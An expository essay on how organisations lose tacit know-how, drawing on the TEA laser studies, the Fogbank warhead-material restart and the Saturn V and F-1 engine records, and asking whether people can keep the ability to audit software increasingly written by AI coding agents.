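# Lost institutional know-how and the human capacity to audit machine-run systems

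## Know-how, records and the ability to check a machine

Institutional know-how is what an organisation can do through its people, records, tools and suppliers together. Organisations sometimes lose it. American weapons plants struggled to make the warhead material Fogbank again after production had stopped, and no factory today can build a Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Many banks and government offices depend on old programs in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960 that few young programmers learn. AI systems now write a growing share of the world's software. If know-how disappears in software too, people may lose the ability to check what the machines are doing as well as to do the work themselves.

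Suppose a pension office pays its pensioners with a forty-year-old program, and the team that wrote it has retired. The money goes out every month, and on most days nobody has a reason to look at the code. But the program underpays widows who remarried before a certain date. Somebody has to notice the error, find its source, and fix it without breaking the rest of the program. If the people who could build such a program have gone, who can tell whether it is working properly?

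### What the records leave out

The answer depends partly on how much of the team's knowledge is recorded. Explicit knowledge is expressed in words, numbers or drawings, which people can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what people show in their actions but have not fully written down, or cannot. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the term. He started from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell", which *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes from his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

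The sociologist Harry Collins looked for such knowledge in physics laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure an electric current tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly, and the design prevents this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The laser suited Collins's purpose well because it was small and fairly cheap, anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days, and success was clear, since the laser either produced a beam or did not.

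In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, and later those of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Although there was already a considerable literature on the subject, nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve transfers of the technique between laboratories, and in four of them somebody had moved from one laboratory to the other for a longer stay.

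Collins later explained one cause of failure in an interview with Physics Today. A circuit diagram shows a capacitor and an electrode with a line between them. Because the capacitor was big and heavy, builders who had only the diagram stood it on the bench. This made the lead to the electrode too long, so its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change of current) was too high and the laser would not fire. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built a frame too.

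The experts often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on the equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A group that believed this found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn the technique from a go-between who had all the details but had never built a laser.

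Secrecy accounts for some of this. The universities were competing, some physicists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles proved the result without enabling anyone to repeat it. But secrecy poorly explains the banister rail, or the British group that built an apparently exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Collins granted that a new experimental field was unusually favourable to his thesis, because few of the physicists had learned the craft in their training.

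The missing knowledge may have been possible to write down. Once somebody has noticed that the lead must be short, they can record it in one sentence. By the time Collins published, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings, instructions for making the machining tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was working from it, but had first telephoned the people who wrote it to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

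Collins thought that some knowledge cannot be written down at all, and gave an example from school algebra. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and on a cold day as on a warm one, but can stand for a different number in the next equation. A list of such rules, however long, would still be no guide to using *x* in a new case.

The management writer Ikujiro Nonaka claimed that tacit knowledge can be converted into explicit knowledge, and the "knowledge management" business grew up in the 1990s partly because of that claim. *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* calls it an egregious misrepresentation of Polanyi. If Nonaka is right, an organisation can interview engineers near retirement and keep most of what they know, whereas on Polanyi's view the interviews will miss something however long they last.

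Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how little energy a vibrating crystal loses. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) attributed the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

### People, records, tools and suppliers

In a 2010 book that Taber (2013) reviewed, Collins argued that communities hold an important form of tacit knowledge collectively, and that individuals draw on it as members. If he is right, an organisation can lose know-how by breaking up a team, even when every member is alive and willing to talk.

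The laser laboratories relied on records, tools and suppliers as well as people. Their records included articles, equations and drawings. Tools mattered too, and a workshop that could not machine the electrodes was stuck until somebody thought of using a file. Two Canadian firms became suppliers after buying the rights to make the laser. The laboratories that sold the rights gave the firms engineers' drawings and kept advising them afterwards, which suggests that neither side expected the drawings to be enough. One British laboratory failed to build a laser and bought one instead, so, like most owners of machines, it had a machine it could not make.

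A good supplier can make up for missing skill in this way for years. The arrangement lasts as long as the supplier does.

### Understanding, repairing and auditing

People who say that nobody "knows" an old system any more may mean that nobody can understand, repair, audit or oversee it. Understanding a system means being able to explain why it is built as it is and predict how it will behave if something changes. Repairing it means getting it working again after a fault. Auditing it means having someone who is able to find fault examine whether it does what it should. Oversight is broader than audit because it is a continuing power to notice that a system is going wrong and to correct or stop it.

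In ordinary life, a person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who compares a kitchen clock with the radio time signal every morning can establish that the clock loses four minutes a day. That is a sound audit, though the person may not know how a clock works or be able to repair it. The check is possible because the time signal is an independent standard and the fault shows on the dial. It would not reveal that a spring was about to break, because the dial doesn't show that.

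Being able to build a machine does not guarantee understanding it either. One developer of a later version of the TEA laser told Collins they had four contradictory theories of how it worked. But long practice in building lasers could help a person diagnose someone else's laser. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. The physicist said that only previous experience had made this visible.

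For software there is a formal definition of how checkable a piece of work is. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little human input. They define verifiability as

V(H, C) = E[A(s, y*)]

Here H is the human, C is the coding agent, s is the human's verdict on a piece of the agent's work, y* is the true verdict, and A measures how well the two verdicts agree. E is the average over many pieces of work. If A is simple accuracy and a reviewer judges 70 out of 100 changes correctly, V is 0.7. V depends on both the human and the agent, so it can fall because the agent's output gets longer and harder to read, or because the reviewer knows less.

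However, simple accuracy can overstate how well a reviewer audits. If 95 of the 100 changes are sound, a reviewer who approves everything unread scores 0.95 but misses the five faulty changes that an auditor needs to catch.

### How much of the work AI now does

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly report of the site where developers store and share much of the world's code, describes record activity as developers build with agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) gives the report's figures for pull requests, which are proposed changes that need approval before they join a program. Agents drafted 17% of new pull requests on the site in March 2026 and more than 40%, or 110 million, in September. Developers sent code to the site 17.9 billion times over the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, as Constantin reported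 in *GitHub Universe* (2026).

At some AI companies the share is higher still. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result. It also cites a survey by the company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

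These numbers measure different things. GitHub counts proposals, Google counts new code, and Sonar asked people to estimate. No reliable figure exists for the whole industry.

The closest count of AI's role in infrastructure is for open-source software, the freely available code on which many other systems depend. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories of critical open-source software. Agents co-authored 2% of contributions in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, while the proportion of rejected contributions fell. The count misses code that developers copied from an AI system without crediting it. None of these figures measures how far AI operates power grids, waterworks or telephone networks.

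Checking code has not sped up along with writing it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the gain did not fully reach the firms' output because work piled up at code review, where colleagues examine a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes were sent back for revision. This is good evidence that an organisation's capacity to make software can grow faster than its capacity to check it. It is not evidence that reviewers had lost skill, because they may simply have had more code to read, or worse code.

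### The argument in four premises

The worry that people will lose the ability to check and mend such systems rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The ability to make, repair or check a system rests partly on knowledge that practising people have and that the records lack.
2. That knowledge fades, or never forms, when a machine does the work.
3. Auditing and repair need that knowledge.
4. Neither preservation programmes nor AI itself makes good the loss at acceptable cost.

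Therefore people will lose the ability to audit and repair AI-run systems unless they deliberately keep it.

The conclusion depends on all four. If good records were enough, for instance, a new team could learn the pension program from them when it needed to, and losing the old team would not matter much. The best evidence on this comes from organisations that tried to restart something using the old documents.

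The claim about fading covers two processes that need different evidence. Deskilling is the decline of a skill in people who once had it, after a machine takes over the work that used it. A researcher can look for it by testing the same people before and after. Newcomers who have only ever worked beside the machine have no earlier skill to lose, so a researcher has to compare them with people who learned the job without it.

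Only some audits require a practitioner's knowledge. The owner of the kitchen clock did not need it. A clerk who works out one widow's pension by hand from the regulations and compares the answer with the payment could also catch the error without reading the program. But the clerk has to think of testing that widow's case, and still cannot fix the program. Wang and colleagues take a stricter view for software. Their definition of verification presupposes that people can understand what the agent has produced.

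"Acceptable cost" has no fixed value. An organisation has to weigh the recovery cost of a lost capability (the money, time and people needed to regain it) against the expense of maintaining the capability and the damage a fault could do in the meantime. AI may lower the recovery cost, since a system that can write a program may also be able to explain an old one, but somebody then has to judge the explanation. Wang and colleagues describe a small version of this problem in everyday programming, where the same AI often writes both the code and its tests. The tests are then not independent evidence that the code is right, so the developer has to check them as well.

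## Fogbank: making a warhead material again after production stopped

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stop working and no new generation learns from them, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". The paper largely rejects the common view that the atomic bomb cannot be uninvented because the knowledge of how to make one will always exist. Little in the paper's reasoning is specific to weapons, so if the argument is sound, a society can keep every document about a technology and still lose the ability to build it.

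### The uninvention argument

The two set out their argument in a newspaper article the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which others can acquire only from the people who have it or by long trial and error. If those people die without successors, their knowledge is lost, and anyone who wants it back has to go through something like the original invention.

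Much of the evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a weapon whose design they already had. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the most sophisticated in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain, which had lent scientists to the American project, also took longer than the Americans. Neither comparison isolates the effect of missing skill. The Soviet Union, for example, also had to produce its own plutonium in a country devastated by war, which was a massive effort in itself.

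MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives. The designers stressed that their large computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The country had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking fast as they retired.

The word "uninvented" overstates MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. They accepted that a country could reinvent the weapons, and that people willing to take short cuts might make something crude fairly quickly. They claimed only that starting again would be much harder than most people assume, more like inventing than copying. They also thought that a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of the same loss without disarmament. The United States had stopped its underground tests in 1992, so the conditions for checking this idea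 were already in place.

*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) is a Sandia National Laboratories report by an anthropologist who had spent six years observing weapons staff at Los Alamos. Staff there feared losing knowledge. They joked about being relics and dinosaurs, and one senior engineer worried that younger colleagues could not carry out a test if asked. But the report described the programmes as "remarkably healthy" nearly fifteen years after testing stopped. Many of the most experienced designers had left, yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the weapons. The anthropologist concluded that the field was both "more stable and more contested" than MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined.

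The explanation depends on what anthropologists call a community of practice, a group of people who pursue the same work together over time and come to share tools, habits and a sense of who they are. When testing ended, this community stayed together. Several thousand physicists, engineers and technicians remained at the same institutions with generous funding, where newcomers could still join them, and they worked out new ways of judging the weapons through computation and smaller experiments.

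This is a good reason to expect know-how to outlast the activity that first produced it. It is weaker evidence that the know-how is intact, because the lack of an open challenge shows only that people are confident, and they could be wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi could also reply that their main condition for loss, that nobody takes over from the practitioners, was not met, because the laboratories still had younger staff. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, later took a wider view, in which a weapons complex breaks down when its materials, competencies, meanings and institutions unravel, and the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of that.

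Both sides in this exchange were concerned mostly with designers. In one corner of the manufacturing side, the community really had dispersed.

### A factory, its staff and its records

Fogbank is a material used in some American nuclear warheads. Its composition and function are secret, but the lessons of the case don't depend on them. American plants made it in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, the government decided to end production and dismantle the factory. By then, the W88 warhead had gone out of production, and nobody yet planned to refurbish another warhead, the W76.

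Without nuclear tests, the United States could not readily replace old warheads with new designs, so in 1996 the Department of Energy began a programme to refurbish the existing ones and keep them in service for another 20 to 30 years. The W76 warhead, which the Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles, needed new Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the warheads, had to produce it.

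The main public account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the unclassified version of a secret report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. When the W76 programme began in 2000, NNSA counted Fogbank among its highest risks. The material was hard to make, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Only a pilot plant remained of the old production facilities at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, and it could make small quantities for tests.

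Within about a decade, the agency had lost most of its people and tools for this task, and it had few records. It knew this, and it had seven years before the first refurbished warhead was due.

### The plan of 2000

NNSA's first refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, had recently run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. GAO attributed part of the delay to restarting a production complex that had atrophied. In its own review of the programme, NNSA warned staff not to assume that they could make something again just because they had made it before.

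NNSA therefore planned to build a new Fogbank plant early enough to relearn the process before full production began. Staff would practise in the pilot plant during construction. The agency would also develop an alternative material that was easier to make, in case the relearning failed.

The new plant opened about a year late, which used up half of the two years NNSA had allowed for testing and perfecting the process. NNSA had set the opening for March 2005 and worked backwards to a building schedule with no allowance for delay. But Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. The contractor and NNSA also disagreed about how to apply the safety guidelines. Late in the project, NNSA ordered stricter ones, which meant installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes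 and bad weather. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle the dispute because the construction project answered to a different office.

NNSA had planned for having forgotten how to make Fogbank, but not for being out of practice at building factories. An organisation that lists the skills it has lost will probably include those closest to the product and miss the ones it needs to get started.

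Work in the pilot plant began on time in 2000 but stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads it then considered more urgent. NNSA funded more pilot work from 2004, once it expected the new plant to be late. In this later work, staff found that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, and they adjusted their methods. They learned this by making the material, and they had done less of this work than planned.

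NNSA dropped the alternative material almost at once. It was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, even though its own review had warned against that assumption. It also had better reasons, since computer models at Los Alamos could not yet show conclusively that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. The agency returned to the idea only in March 2007, after the models had improved.

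The pilot plant was the only one of the three parts whose money went to other weapons. NNSA mentioned a failure of this kind in its published reply to GAO, saying that it had identified a plan to reduce the risk on one of the weapons but that funding priorities had kept it from fully carrying out the plan.

### The emergency of 2007 and its cost

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants. NNSA still had to postpone the first warhead from September 2007 to September 2008, and it met the new date.

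The Navy had planned to start putting refurbished warheads on its submarines in April 2008 but had to wait until April 2009. In the meantime, it replaced ageing parts in the old warheads. To catch up, NNSA planned to produce more warheads each year than it had first intended. Its production officials said they might miss the new targets if they didn't get extra resources or if they ran into another problem.

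GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. That total included $22 million to solve the production problems and $23 million to develop the alternative material. The remaining $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby during fiscal year 2008, when it had no refurbished W76s to assemble.

Part of the standby money maintained the skills of the technicians who would later assemble the warheads, so it was not all wasted. In the same year, NNSA spent slightly more to avoid losing this capability than it spent to recover another it had already lost.

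The full recovery cost more than $69 million, because that figure covers only what NNSA spent beyond its plans. It leaves out the relearning that NNSA had planned for, including the new plant. The overrun was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA expected the whole W76 refurbishment to cost in its 2009 baseline. That percentage is rough, because the agency often changed its accounting rules and the planned number of warheads, and the baseline had been $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006. For a government with a large weapons budget, the lost year probably mattered more than the money.

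Reusing old stock can cost less than restarting production, but it works only until the stock runs out. The same GAO report describes such a case, the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which required a material that NNSA no longer manufactured. NNSA first thought it could reuse the old material, then found that it failed under certain conditions, and overspent by $11 million on a substitute that it could not get to work. It met its deadline because the military relaxed the requirement, the number of bombs to refurbish fell by about two-thirds, and older bombs due to be scrapped contained enough of the original material.

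The B61 requirement dated from the 1960s and described conditions that the military no longer used. The record had survived and NNSA followed it, but the military took about four years to tell the agency that the requirement was out of date and to change it. The Air Force officer who should have overseen the B61 work lacked the expertise to do it.

### Lost knowledge or lost capacity

GAO stated that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA denied this in answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to produce Fogbank. It said it had closed a factory, had to recreate production capacity from the start, and met the difficulties that anyone should expect with a complex material. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated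 the task.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. Losing capacity means no longer having the plant, equipment and trained workforce to make something, while losing knowledge means that people given all the equipment would still not know how to use it properly. NNSA's word "recipe" suggests written instructions, but an agency can have instructions and still be unable to make the product. Collins's laser builders could not build a working laser when they had only articles and circuit diagrams.

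The order of events supports GAO's account. If NNSA had lost only its factory, a new one with calibrated instruments and certified staff should have produced usable Fogbank. The new plant opened in about 2006, but the material was still unusable in March 2007. GAO also reported that NNSA had recognised, when it drew up its plan, that it lacked the knowledge and expertise as well as the facilities. In its published reply to the classified version of the report in December 2008, NNSA generally agreed with the report and did not dispute this point, though it sent further comments that remain secret. The public denial came in August 2009, when the press was using Fogbank to question the whole refurbishment programme.

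*Analyst Warns of US Fissile Fizzle*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also seems to describe this episode. In it, the defence analyst Tom Scheber discusses a warhead refurbishment at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee town where Y-12 stands. Officials there "still had the plan in place, but couldn't make it work", and had to rehire experts who had retired long before. The article doesn't name Fogbank, and its figures of nearly $60 million and seven years differ somewhat from GAO's. If it is the same case, the records were better than GAO implied but still weren't enough.

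In response to a Washington Post article that blamed an untrained workforce and outdated facilities, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) argued from GAO's findings that poor planning and managerial incompetence mattered at least as much. GAO's text supports this. GAO observed that the one-year delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and that NNSA might have avoided delays and extra costs if it had followed its own plan.

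Management explains the timing well, but it does less to explain why anyone had to relearn the process. If the plant had opened in March 2005, NNSA would still have run into the bad batches, though presumably sooner and with more time to deal with them. Only the alternative material offered a way to do without the old know-how, and it was uncertain whether the models available in 2000 could ever have satisfied the Navy.

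Everyone involved had a stake in how the Fogbank failure was explained. Some people in Washington wanted to design a new warhead, and they took Fogbank as proof that refurbishing old ones would fail in the long run as materials changed and experts left. Their opponents had reason to blame poor management, which better managers could correct. *Curating the Stockpile*, by NukeWatch, a group that favours eventual disarmament, takes the second view and argues that NNSA only had to give some emphasis to restarting production. NNSA began making Fogbank again in the spring of 2008 and was still making it in August 2009. It described the new material as at least as good as the old.

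### What the first makers had not known

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in a journal published by the Los Alamos laboratory, explained how production had resumed. The title of the article, to which NukeWatch links, seems to contradict NNSA's insistence that it had lost no knowledge. The trouble involved an impurity that the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known was important.

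They therefore had no reason to write it down. Even complete records of what they knew, or thorough interviews before they retired, would have missed it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now runs programmes to preserve its knowledge, but such programmes can only capture what somebody knows, or at least does in front of a colleague.

This makes Fogbank a stranger case than the lasers. A visitor to a working laser laboratory could see the short capacitor lead that was missing from the diagrams, and somebody there had that knowledge in practice, even if they had never put it into words. Nobody at the old Fogbank plant knew about the impurity in any form, yet the plant made good material. An institution's know-how can therefore include things that none of its members know, as long as it keeps working in the same way.

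The scientists who found the cause learned something their predecessors had never known, and the restart left NNSA with a better understanding of its own product than it had had in the 1980s. Keeping the workers would not have given the agency that explanation, though keeping the plant running might well have meant that it never needed one. On this point, Fogbank does not support the conclusion people often cite it for, that skill is lost when experienced workers leave.

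NNSA's ability to check the material held up better than its ability to make it. Staff had requirements to compare the batches with, so they recognised in March 2007 that the batches were no good, well before the plant could produce good ones. But the requirements covered only properties that somebody had thought to specify, so checking against them could miss other differences. This may be one reason why the Navy placed so much value on a material that had been through nuclear tests.

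The case clearly shows a loss of capacity, since the factory was gone and NNSA had to build another. It also shows a loss of practical knowledge, which GAO asserted and NNSA partly conceded, though the pilot plant recovered some of it. The impurity problem came from a gap in understanding that had gone unnoticed during continuous production and came to light after the break. It is impossible to tell from the published record how much of the lost year each of these problems caused, because the staff and the plant were gone and NNSA had kept few records in the first place.

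## The Saturn V: what survived in the records and what did not

NNSA had few records to work from when it restarted Fogbank. NASA has many records of the Saturn V, yet people still argue about whether anyone could build the rocket again. The Saturn V stood 110 metres tall and flew 13 times between 1967 and 1973. Five Rocketdyne F-1 engines powered its first stage. NASA then turned to the Space Shuttle, which used quite different engines, and the F-1 went out of production.

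### The story of the lost blueprints

The popular story is that NASA lost or destroyed the Saturn V blueprints. The planetary scientist John Lewis gave a version of it in his 1996 book *Mining the Sky*. He had looked for the plans some years earlier without success and concluded that they had "evidently been 'lost'" (quoted in Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost*). Some people who believe NASA faked the Moon landings then took the missing plans as a sign that the rocket had never worked.

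In March 2000, Paul Shawcross of NASA's Office of Inspector General answered that the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which had designed the rocket, held the blueprints on microfilm, and that a federal archive in East Point, Georgia, had 2,900 cubic feet (82 cubic metres) of Saturn documents. *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans* (2008), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, reproduces the statement. Shawcross added that there was no point in even thinking about rebuilding the rocket, because hundreds of thousands of its parts were no longer made.

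In 2006 the space historian Dwayne Day reported in The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* that he had found nothing close to a complete set of Saturn V plans. He had searched the National Archives near Atlanta and archives at Marshall, the Kennedy Space Center, Houston and Fort Worth. The Atlanta records ran to hundreds of thousands of pages but had considerable gaps. According to Day, he found no complete set because none had ever existed.

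Shawcross and Day can both be right, because "blueprints" can mean more than drawings. A drawing gives the shape of a part, but a factory also needs calculations, material specifications and assembly instructions to make it, and Day was counting all of these. The catalogue of the Atlanta records, the National Archives' *Description of Records of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, fits Day's account. It lists many letters, minutes, test reports and engineering drawings, but one series of specifications covers only "portions of the technical specifications" of Apollo's subsystems.

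In 1991 NASA's Marshall center also sorted its old Saturn files into two lists on a form, *Request for Records Disposition Authority*. The files to keep permanently included specifications, drawings, design reviews and progress reports. The list of files to destroy, apparently in January 1997, was several times as long and included component logbooks, inspection logs, quality-assurance papers and some twenty boxes of engine reports from Rocketdyne and its parent company. The form doesn't prove that anyone destroyed them, though a note on it mentions earlier disposals. If the plan went ahead, Marshall lost many of the records of how people had built and checked the rocket, though it kept the records of the intended design.

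Even the surviving papers are hard to use. Keith Cowing, who edits the website NASA Watch and has worked on recovering old NASA data, said in an interview excerpted in SpaceRef's *Learning New Things From Old Stuff* that the archive was badly organised and largely forgotten. Cowing most missed an explanation of how engineers in the 1960s worked and what their terms meant. The engineers had no reason to write one, since everybody they dealt with already knew.

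### Contractors, tools and hands

Contractors built the Saturn V for NASA. Boeing made the first stage, North American Aviation the second and Douglas Aircraft the third, while IBM built the ring of instruments that guided the rocket. Much of the technical documentation belonged to these companies and stayed in their plants. Day points out that a contractor had to keep such papers after its contract ended only if the contract required it. This was normal practice. When the Air Force buys a fighter plane, it gets the maintenance and repair manuals, but the manufacturer keeps the detailed documents on how to build the plane.

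NASA could own a rocket and understand it well enough to launch it without having the papers needed to build another. The division of labour may also have scattered knowledge of how the stages worked together. In Vice's *Saturn V Got Us To the Moon, and Then Disappeared*, Amy Shira Teitel speculates that only a handful of engineers at Marshall understood the whole vehicle, and that they took many of their papers home. The three complete Saturn Vs on public display would help a new team understand the rocket's structure, but would help much less with the reasons for its design.

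By the mid-1970s, the contractors had also scrapped the purpose-built equipment used to assemble the rocket, such as jigs that could hold fuel tanks ten metres across. This equipment took up factory space that the owner wanted for other work. Even with perfect plans for the rocket, anyone rebuilding it would also need plans for these tools.

Day's last point is that the workers had skills that their written instructions left out. House plans don't explain how to hammer in a nail, which is fine as long as there are carpenters. For the Saturn V, the people with such skills were welders and machinists who learned to make one particular object and then moved to other jobs.

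### Rocketdyne's record of its own craft

NASA and Rocketdyne tried to save this kind of knowledge about the engines before it was lost. The F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program began in the late 1960s, while Rocketdyne still had the people who made the engine, to help with a future restart of production. According to an inventory that Day cites, the program produced twenty volumes on the F-1, on subjects such as the injector rings, the valves, the electrical cables, and the assembly and checking of the finished engine. Shawcross's "dozens of volumes" probably also includes those on the J-2, the upper-stage engine, which Rocketdyne documented in the same way.

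Rocketdyne also recorded interviews with the people who had designed and manufactured the engine. Interviewers asked which parts had been difficult to make and what tricks the workers had learned from building successive engines. Questions about trouble, rather than official procedure, are a good way to get at tacit knowledge. They would probably have brought out something like the short capacitor lead that Collins's laser builders needed, if somebody remembered having had trouble with it.

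NASA also kept hardware. Day counted five engines in storage at NASA's Michoud Assembly Facility, and others were in museums. A stored engine preserves details that nobody thought to record, though later engineers have to work out which ones matter.

The real test of the program would be for a new workforce to build an F-1 from its volumes and tapes, and nobody has tried this. The closest thing to such a test is a study Rocketdyne carried out about twenty years later, which relied heavily on people who had built the engine.

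### The price of a restart in 1992

Around 1990 NASA was considering a return to the Moon and needed a very large rocket. One candidate engine was the F-1A, a more powerful version of the F-1. Rocketdyne had already demonstrated the F-1A's improvements on two engines, and in 1992 the company studied what it would take to put the F-1A into production.

Rocketdyne first counted its people and found 248 active staff with F-1 experience in engineering, quality or manufacturing, and another 76 who had retired but were available. It estimated that reopening the production line would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, including $100 million for four test engines and a spare. Each production engine would then cost $15 million if NASA ordered at least 40 and took ten to twelve a year.

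The full cost of an engine depends on how many engines share the cost of the restart. If R is the restart cost, n the number of engines and u the price of each, then

cost per engine = u + R/n

For 40 engines, the restart cost per engine, R/n, is $315 million divided by 40, or about $7.9 million. This raises the price of each engine by about half, to about $22.9 million. Forty engines would have been enough for eight rockets of the Saturn V's design. If NASA had wanted only two, the restart would have added $31.5 million to each of the ten engines, more than twice the unit price, which would presumably have risen too.

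The $315 million apparently excluded the special stands on which Rocketdyne had tested the F-1. A conference paper from the same year by B. W. Shelton of Marshall and T. Murphy of Rocketdyne included the test facilities and estimated the cost at about $500 million, according to a summary by David Portree that survives in a mailing-list message from Gary (2003). Spread over 40 engines, that restart cost adds $12.5 million to each. Shelton and Murphy also reported that suppliers existed for all the major parts, so the shortage Shawcross described for the whole rocket did not rule out restarting production of the engine.

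Developing the F-1 had taken eight years and cost $1.77 billion in 1991 dollars, by Rocketdyne's estimate. Restarting it would have cost 18% of that, or 28% with the test facilities. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected that rebuilding the bomb would come close to reinventing it. The much lower figure for the F-1 doesn't contradict them, because hundreds of the people who had made the engine were still there.

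The estimate may be optimistic, because Rocketdyne would have received the contract and so had a reason to make the job look manageable. Restarts can also go wrong in ways that planners did not foresee, as with Fogbank, which ran $69 million over budget. But Rocketdyne had restarted an engine line before. It stopped making the engine for the Delta rocket in 1968 and reopened the line in 1989. Shelton and Murphy also cited the Atlas rocket as a line that had come back after about twenty years. These completed restarts are stronger evidence than a forecast, although both engines were much smaller than the F-1.

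The estimate also went out of date quickly. NASA's lunar plans came to nothing, and by 2006 Day thought the figures needed "several grains of salt", since far fewer people with F-1 experience were left. Someone who was 30 when Rocketdyne was building engines in 1965 was 57 at the time of the study and would be 91 in 2026. Day adjusted the $315 million for inflation to get about $445 million in 2005 dollars, but that adjustment does not account for the loss of experienced people.

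### Taking an engine apart

NASA returned to the F-1 around 2012, while designing a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. It wanted to consider boosters that, like the F-1, burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, but nobody at Marshall had real experience with kerosene engines of that size. Two young engineers there, Nick Case and Erin Betts, proposed to gain that experience by dismantling an old F-1. The fullest account of their work is Ars Technica's *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 “moon rocket” engine back to life* (2013).

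They chose engine F-6090, which Rocketdyne had assembled in December 1968 for a Moon mission that NASA later cancelled. The team had original drawings and data packages, but accounts differ on how complete these were. Ars Technica reported that every scrap of Apollo's documentation was still on file. Day's visits to the archives contradict this, and 3D Systems' *Reigniting the F-1 Apollo Engine with Geomagic 3D Scanning Solutions*, a supplier's description of the project, mentions incomplete blueprints. Even complete drawings would not have been enough, because workers had built each engine by hand and each had undocumented quirks.

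The engineers could not open the engine at first because the special tools for its fasteners had disappeared. They scanned the outside by projecting stripes of light onto it and photographing them, then designed new tools from the scan. One bolt in the turbopump needed its own adapter, which they printed from metal powder in less than half a day. They then took the engine apart, scanned the pieces and reassembled the scans on a computer. The scanning covered more than 400 major parts and took four months, according to 3D Systems, and the result was a digital model of the engine as its makers had actually built it.

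Some of what they found was skilled handwork. The engine had thousands of welds, and Case thought a single one might take a day. Workers had drilled by hand the hundreds of holes in the main injector, the metal plate that sprays propellant into the engine. One worker had started a hole in the wrong spot, stopped, and drilled it where it belonged. Rocketdyne kept the plate and would have flown it.

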